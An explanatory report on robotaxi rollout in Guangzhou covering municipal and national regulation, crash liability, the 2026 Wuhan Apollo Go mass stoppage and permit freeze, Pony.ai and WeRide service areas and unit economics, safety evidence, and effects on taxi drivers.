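Qiu (2025) reported in *Pony.ai launches robotaxi routes in Guangzhou* that the regulation commits the city to promoting pilot areas where self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Mixed traffic is hard for a self-driving car because people edge into gaps, wave each other through and break rules. Companies still have to test in these conditions because a taxi service can't rely on empty roads.

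Airports and railway stations supply robotaxi companies with steady demand and long trips. Reaching them usually means using fast roads, where stopping in a lane is much more dangerous than on a side street. Pony.ai announced routes from the city centre to Baiyun Airport and Guangzhou South station a week before the regulation took effect. The company must have obtained permission under the earlier policies, so the regulation gave an existing practice a firmer legal basis.

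The regulation also covers data circulation, but other rules determine much of what Kapok may do with its recordings. National rules in force since October 2021 treat video recorded outside the car as important data if it shows faces or number plates, and a company must store such data in China. Precise mapping from a car counts as surveying, so Kapok would need a surveying licence or a partner with one. The municipal gazette, 广州市人民政府公报 (2024), published the city planning bureau's trial rules on base maps for connected vehicles four months before the regulation took effect.

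If a car commits a traffic violation during a test, the national rules direct the police to deal with the safety operator under ordinary traffic law, even if the system was driving. This makes some sense when the operator has a steering wheel and a brake pedal, but much less when the operator is watching several cars on a screen.

Shenzhen's regulation is clearer about who is liable. According to China Justice Observer's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone* (2022), if a car has a driver, that person is responsible for violations and pays compensation when the car is to blame for a crash. If a fully automated car has no driver, its owner or manager is responsible instead. Whoever pays can recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

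Guangzhou's regulation also covers accidents, but the city has less freedom than Shenzhen to decide who pays. Shenzhen can adapt national laws because it is a special economic zone. Guangzhou has ordinary municipal powers, so its regulation needs the province's approval and cannot replace national rules on compensation. Under the national road traffic law, the compulsory insurer pays first. In a collision between vehicles, the rest is divided according to fault. If a car hits a pedestrian, the car's side normally pays the rest, but it pays less if the pedestrian was at fault. Even if the car's side was not at fault, it can owe up to 10%, unless the pedestrian caused the crash on purpose.

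If Kapok owns the car, runs the service and wrote the software, the victim has one obvious company to pursue. Responsibility is harder to sort out when a taxi firm owns the car, a carmaker built it and Kapok supplies only the software. The victim can claim against the car's side without proving which line of code failed, but the companies may then argue for years over who pays. They would do better to agree on that in their contracts before they start carrying passengers.

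### Nansha and the neighbouring cities

Nansha district has been working on connected vehicles since 2017, and three national bodies have backed looser market-access rules there. The district's action plan, *广州南沙海陆空全空间无人体系建设和低空经济高质量发展行动计划*, sets out 32 measures for unmanned vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. They include drafting local pilot rules that define the duties of each department and operator, and writing technical standards for unmanned systems that enter buildings. Nansha can therefore choose test sites, set local operating procedures and help companies through the process, but it cannot waive the national vehicle standards or change who owes compensation after a crash.

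Kapok would also want to drive to neighbouring cities, since people in Guangzhou routinely travel to Foshan. In January 2026, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Zhuhai, Foshan, Dongguan and Zhongshan began to recognise each other's road tests and demonstration applications, according to 夏. The next month, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that a provincial work plan supported mutual recognition of test results and licences. Kapok should therefore not have to repeat the same tests in each of the six cities.

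The January arrangement does not mention demonstration operation, so a company's permission to charge fares in Guangzhou may not carry over to Shenzhen. InvestHK's *New agreement to boost autonomous driving cross-region cooperation in GBA* described an earlier, broader agreement under which demonstration vehicles would "freely travel" between pilot areas in the region, with Nansha, Hengqin in Zhuhai and Qianhai in Shenzhen as the main examples. Recognition of tests saves a taxi company time and money, but the right to carry paying passengers on the return trip matters more.

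### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. AI Incident Database's *Entity* puts the number at 100 or more. 数智研究社 (2026), in *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日*, puts it at 80 to 100 and says that some were on ring roads, where vehicles rear-ended stationary traffic. In a preliminary notice, police reported no injuries and blamed a system failure.

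One passenger reached customer service within seconds of pressing the emergency button, opened the door and walked away (金融科技日报, 2026, *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆*). Another told reporters that the system kept cutting off the emergency call and that it took more than 20 attempts to reach customer service by phone (凤凰网科技, 2026, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*). At least one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours.

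数智研究社 attributes the stoppage to a lost connection between the cars and Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk" response that made the cars stop where they were. Baidu had not published the cause by early September, so this is an outside explanation, though it fits what happened. Stopping in place is sensible for one car on a quiet street but bad when a hundred cars do it at once, some of them on fast roads.

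Guangzhou's average distance between disengagements would barely reflect a failure that stops many cars at once. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million kilometres in a year and its only disengagements are 100 cars stopping on the same evening. It would still average 100,000 kilometres between disengagements, slightly better than Guangzhou's 2025 record. The measure is useful for comparing how well cars handle ordinary traffic, but a regulator also needs to know whether one fault can stop the whole fleet.

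### What the freeze did in Guangzhou

In April, the press reported a national freeze on new robotaxi permits, and the freeze lasted into the summer. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* on 23 July that authorisations were back in force. Tessier (2026) reported in *Robotaxis en Chine* that the Chinese developer Momenta had obtained a licence to test robotaxis in Shenzhen. Baidu's service returned to parts of Wuhan around the start of August, mostly in outlying districts.

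The freeze on new permits would have made Kapok wait about three months to start testing or move up a stage, while established competitors kept the permits they had. Guangzhou's policy work continued, and the city issued its new catalogue on 30 June, invited companies from across the country to apply, and offered up to 10 million yuan for qualifying projects. In early July it counted 966 test and demonstration vehicles, including buses, road sweepers and heavy lorries as well as taxis. The count shows that the city's programme survived, but it doesn't show how many robotaxis were carrying passengers on a given day.

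The freeze probably did more harm to the city's growth plans. An earlier consultation draft from the industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局), *关于促进汽车产业加快发展的意见（征求意见稿）*, set a target of 10,000 vehicles in commercial self-driving service by 2027, with the whole city open to them. In mid-2026 Guangzhou had fewer than 1,000, even counting test vehicles.

The clearest new safety requirement from these months is in a mandatory national standard for automated driving systems in Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, which 南方网 (2026) reported as published on 4 August. According to 数智研究社, the final draft required a car to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance with its own onboard system. Kapok can therefore use a remote operator as a backup but cannot rely on one alone to keep the car safe. If the city passes the ban in its draft AI regulation that 曹 and colleagues described, Kapok will also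 need a way to intervene when the connection is working.

A 2026 draft of the national road traffic law has a chapter on automated driving, which Newly Possible's *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* indexes. The final law will override any city rule that conflicts with it. Guangdong is also drafting a provincial regulation. 每经网's *多地出台智能网联汽车产业新政 加速布局L3、L4级高阶自动驾驶* (2026) gives 8 December 2026 as the date of the hearing and lists Pony.ai, WeRide and the carmakers XPENG and GAC among those due to attend.

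## How far have Pony.ai and WeRide got in Guangzhou?

Pony.ai and WeRide each started in one outlying district of Guangzhou and now carry paying passengers in much of the centre. Both say that a robotaxi in the city now earns enough to cover its running costs, but both companies still lose money overall. Outsiders have very little information with which to judge their safety.

### Pony.ai moves out of Nansha

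In April 2022, Pony.ai got its first taxi permit, which allowed 100 cars to charge fares across the 803 square kilometres of Nansha. The service began with a safety driver behind the wheel, according to GDToday's *Inside a futuristic driverless taxi in Guangzhou* (2024), which the city government republished on its website. Qiu (2022), in *Company OK'd for self-driving taxis in Guangzhou*, wrongly called the cars "driverless".

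In April 2023 Pony.ai received permission to run 17 cars in Nansha with no staff on board, according to Electrek's *Pony.ai permitted to expand robotaxi rides in China without a safety monitor*. Safety operators watched the rides remotely, and passengers could speak to the company if they needed help. In January 2024 Pony.ai began charging for driverless rides in Nansha, available from 8:00 to 22:30.

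Nansha's wide new roads and fairly light traffic make it a good place for robotaxi companies to learn, but passengers are hard to find there. In February 2025, Pony.ai opened airport and railway routes, which gave it busier places to operate. It received a demonstration licence in April 2026, the same month the press reported the national freeze on new permits. With this licence, Pony.ai expanded in the core districts and joined them to Nansha in a single service area of more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). Passengers can now book a ride from Nansha to the centre.

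The new area covers about a seventh of Guangzhou. If it includes all of Nansha, the rest is little more than 200 square kilometres, but far more people live and work in that part.

On 16 November 2026 Pony.ai added a robotaxi version of Toyota's electric bZ4X. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026) explains that Pony.ai and Toyota designed the car for Level 4 from the start, with redundant control systems. The first one left GAC Toyota's factory in February. Schock's *Pony.ai und Toyota starten bZ4X-Robotaxi in Guangzhou* (2026) places the launch in Nansha and reports that people can call the cars at any hour. The partners want about 1,000 of them in large Chinese cities but have not disclosed a timetable or how many are running in Guangzhou.

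It is hard to tell what share of either company's fleet is in Guangzhou. Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September 2026 and wants 3,500 by the end of the year, but these totals cover every city where it operates. Guangzhou counted only 966 test and demonstration vehicles of all kinds in early July, so most of Pony.ai's cars must be elsewhere, unless the local fleet has grown a lot since then.

### WeRide moves out of Huangpu

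WeRide opened its robotaxi service to the public in November 2019, on roads across about 145 square kilometres of Huangpu. By May 2025 its network also reached Zhujiang New Town (the main business district), the Canton Fair halls, the airport and Guangzhou South station, according to WeRide (2025). In September 2025 it began a 24-hour paid service in Huangpu with nobody at the wheel, using the GXR, a vehicle it had introduced eleven months earlier.

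The extent of the Huangpu service is a little unclear. In the 2025 announcement, WeRide said passengers could hail a driverless GXR anywhere in the district. WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026), published fourteen months later, describes coverage of Huangpu's core areas and all of Tianhe and Haizhu. The narrower description of Huangpu is probably safer. WeRide doesn't specify there whether the cars in Tianhe and Haizhu run without a safety operator on board, so the driverless claim for Huangpu may not apply to them.

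Nansha does not appear in either announcement, so there is no evidence in them that WeRide carries passengers there. The two companies seem to compete mainly in the city centre, at the airport and at the South station.

WeRide also runs robobuses, which follow fixed routes. It got a commercial licence for them in Huangpu in December 2023, and WeRide (2025) calls this the first in China. In May 2025 it started charging fares on a 13.6-kilometre loop in the old city centre, which starts at the Meidong Road terminal in Yuexiu district and takes about 55 minutes. The bus holds six passengers and runs only from 7pm to 9pm. A ticket costs 10 yuan, or 5 during the trial period.

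WeRide gave no passenger numbers for the route, but it is too small to carry many people. One bus has time for two loops in an evening. If six people ride each full loop, the bus carries 12 passengers and collects 120 yuan at the full fare, or 60 yuan at the trial fare. Shorter trips would let more people use the same seats, but the route is still a demonstration that adds little to the city's bus service.

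### Does a robotaxi in Guangzhou pay for itself?

Both companies base their financial claims on "unit economics", which means one car's revenue minus the costs assigned to it. Pony.ai reported in November 2025 that its seventh-generation cars had broken even in Guangzhou on this measure. In Pony AI's *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025), its finance chief, Leo Wang, gave figures of 23 orders and 299 yuan of net revenue per car per day, after discounts and refunds. That is 13 yuan, or just under two dollars, per order. The costs Wang listed were hardware depreciation, charging, remote assistance, ground support, maintenance, insurance, parking and network fees.

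This result came very early, just two weeks after the cars entered commercial service, according to Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Gen-7 Robotaxi Achieves Major Profitability Milestone, Targets Tripling Fleet Next Year*. New cars need few repairs, and some of the first passengers were surely just curious. Pony.ai has since reported the same milestone in Shenzhen, which makes the Guangzhou result look less like a fluke. But the headline of China Daily's *Pony.ai 7th-gen Robotaxi turns profitable in Guangzhou* (2025), an advertorial on a Nansha government site, overstated the result, because Pony.ai had claimed only that a car's revenue covered the costs assigned to it.

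A year later, in its results for the third quarter of 2026, WeRide reported that its unit economics in Guangzhou had turned positive and that its cars in China averaged 21 orders a day, with a peak of 33 for a single car. 凤凰网's *文远知行2026年第三季度收入增长88%，为何经调整亏损扩大了22%？* (2026) treats the 21 orders as a Guangzhou figure and notes that WeRide did not publish a profit or loss per car.

The rough calculation below shows how a car could break even at 21 orders. The number of orders comes from WeRide, the fare is Pony.ai's 2025 average, and all the costs are assumptions.

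| Item | Yuan per car per day |
|---|---|
| Revenue: 21 orders at an assumed 13 yuan | 273 |
| Car: assumed price of 250,000 yuan, spread over six years | −114 |
| Charging | −35 |
| Insurance | −20 |
| Remote assistance: 600 yuan a day per staffed desk, shared by 30 cars | −20 |
| Ground staff, maintenance, cleaning, parking and data | −60 |
| **Left over** | **24** |

So the claim is plausible, but the margin is thin. If the car lasts five years instead of six, depreciation rises to 137 yuan a day and the surplus falls to 1 yuan. If orders drop from 21 to 19, the car loses about 2 yuan a day.

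Remote staffing matters even more. Pony.ai said in 2025 that it was on track to have one remote assistant for every 30 cars by the end of that year, the ratio used in the table. At the transport ministry's minimum of one remote safety operator for every three cars, remote staff would cost 200 yuan per car per day, and the car in the example would lose 156 yuan. A company may count assistants and safety operators separately, but the result still depends heavily on how many people the city requires it to employ.

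### Why the companies still lose money

虎嗅网's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) identifies what Pony.ai's unit economics don't include: research at head office, the cost of starting up in new cities, and expansion abroad. These costs are much larger than anything the Guangzhou cars bring in. In the third quarter of 2026, the two companies' accounts looked like this:

| Million yuan | Pony.ai | WeRide |
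|---|---|---|
| Revenue, all businesses | 298.8 | 321.5 |
| Research and development | 402.7 | 465 |
| Net loss | 914.1 | 310.0 |
| Adjusted net loss | 327.7 | 336.5 |

The adjusted figures are better for comparing the businesses because they exclude share-based pay and changes in the value of certain investments. Pony.ai's net loss more than doubled from a year earlier, mainly because its financial investments fell in value. WeRide's net loss was almost flat, partly because departing staff gave up share awards, which let the company reverse costs it had already recorded. Excluding that effect, its loss grew by 22.1%, as 凤凰网 notes.

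At the example's surplus of 24 yuan per car per day, WeRide would need about 210,000 cars to pay for its research in that quarter. It had just over 2,300 robotaxis worldwide at the end of October. The surplus per car should grow as hardware gets cheaper, and WeRide has other income, including from driver-assistance systems for carmakers. Even so, breaking even in one city would leave the company far from profitable.

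WeRide also earns most of its robotaxi revenue abroad, where local partners pay for the fleets and WeRide supplies the technology and remote support. Its total robotaxi revenue passed 100 million yuan in a quarter for the first time, and over 90% of it came from abroad. If the total was only slightly above 100 million, WeRide earned about 10 million yuan from robotaxis in China that quarter.

Ten million yuan a quarter is surprisingly little for a fleet averaging 21 orders per car a day. At 273 yuan a day, one car earns about 25,000 yuan in a quarter, so 10 million yuan is the revenue of about 400 cars. WeRide had more than 1,800 robotaxis at the end of July, about 400 of them in the Middle East. If most of the other 1,400 were in China and each completed 21 orders a day, the average fare would have been under 4 yuan. More likely, the average covers only cars in regular paid service, and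 many others were being tested or waiting for permits. The Guangzhou claim can still be true for the cars in service, but it doesn't show that WeRide's whole Chinese fleet covers its costs.

Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue rose 165.4% from a year earlier to 119.1 million yuan, but that includes car sales to partners as well as fares. A sale brings in money once, and the partner will buy more cars only if the first ones attract enough passengers. Fare income grew by almost 400%, though Pony.ai didn't publish the amount or Guangzhou's share of it.

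### How safe are the cars?

WeRide said in September 2025 that its robotaxis had "safely operated for over 2,200 days". The statement doesn't include the number of crashes or the distance driven, so readers can't calculate a crash rate from it. It's also unclear what WeRide counts as unsafe.

Insurance prices are better evidence, because an insurer that underestimates the cost of crashes loses money. Pony.ai reports that the premium for a seventh-generation car fell by 19% on renewal, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a driver, down from about 50% in 2025. The drop suggests that the first year's claims were low. However, the figures cover the company's seventh-generation fleet rather than Guangzhou alone, and the premium could be low for other reasons. Pony.ai may get a bulk discount, for instance, or the insurer may be accepting a thin margin to keep a growing customer.

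Guangzhou ought to know much more about the cars' safety than it has published. *从载人到载物，广州以监管创新激活无人驾驶装备产业* (蒋, 2026) describes a safety-monitoring platform that the city has built up over almost nine years of tests. Liu Bing, who heads the city's public-transport data company, told a conference that staged permits let supervision keep pace with the number of vehicles on the road. That is a sensible approach, but Liu's account doesn't mention crashes, injuries or stoppages. The city has published distances driven and its best average distance between disengagements, but neither can replace a crash count, because a car can go a long way without a human taking over and still hit someone.

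For comparison, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, studied Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. It used federal crash reports covering about 50 million driverless miles in four cities from 2021 to 2024. 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026) reports that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The institute cautioned that Waymo stayed off motorways, did much of its driving on slow streets and covered nearly half its distance without passengers, which reduces the number of people who can be hurt. In Austin, where Waymo had driven little, its crash rate was slightly higher than that of humans.

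This doesn't show that Pony.ai or WeRide is as safe as Waymo, since they use different software on different roads. But Guangzhou could make a similar comparison with its own records. Test vehicles had driven 26.33 million kilometres in the city by July 2026, or about 16 million miles. At the American rates, human drivers would have had about 66 crashes over that distance and Waymo about 21. That gap is large enough that residents could learn a good deal about the vehicles' safety from a published crash count, if it came with a definition of a crash and a local figure for human drivers.

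### Taxi drivers and new competitors

There is even less evidence on how robotaxis have affected Guangzhou's taxi drivers. *从“能跑”到“好用”，无人驾驶加速驶向现实生活* (叶 and 王, 2026) reports worries about drivers' jobs across China but gives no figures for jobs or earnings in Guangzhou. In October 2026 the State Council's general office told officials to be careful about how widely and how fast AI enters labour-intensive industries, and to limit the harm to workers.

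New jobs in remote supervision will replace only some of the driving jobs. An ordinary fleet of 1,000 taxis needs at least 1,000 drivers, and more if the cars run in shifts. 叶 and 王 calculate that the transport ministry's ratio would create over 300 jobs for every 1,000 driverless taxis. Pony.ai's technology chief, Lou Tiancheng, says daily operations need just three people per 100 cars, or 30 per 1,000, although 虎嗅网 notes that it is unclear which staff this includes.

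Pony.ai and WeRide also face more competition at home. Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, has carried passengers in driverless cars in Guangzhou for a year, and people in Huangpu, WeRide's main base, can call one through the ordinary Didi app. According to *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026), the carmaker received that approval in October 2026. Its service, YOYO, is open only to people with invitation codes for now, and XPENG plans to expand the service area gradually.

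XPENG builds its own cars and wants partners to run the fleets, while it earns money from hardware, technology services and a share of fares. It will use the demonstration period to measure how busy the cars are and what the service costs. More robotaxis could persuade more people to try one, but could also push fares down and leave each car with fewer orders. In the example above, a WeRide car would lose money again with just two fewer orders a day.
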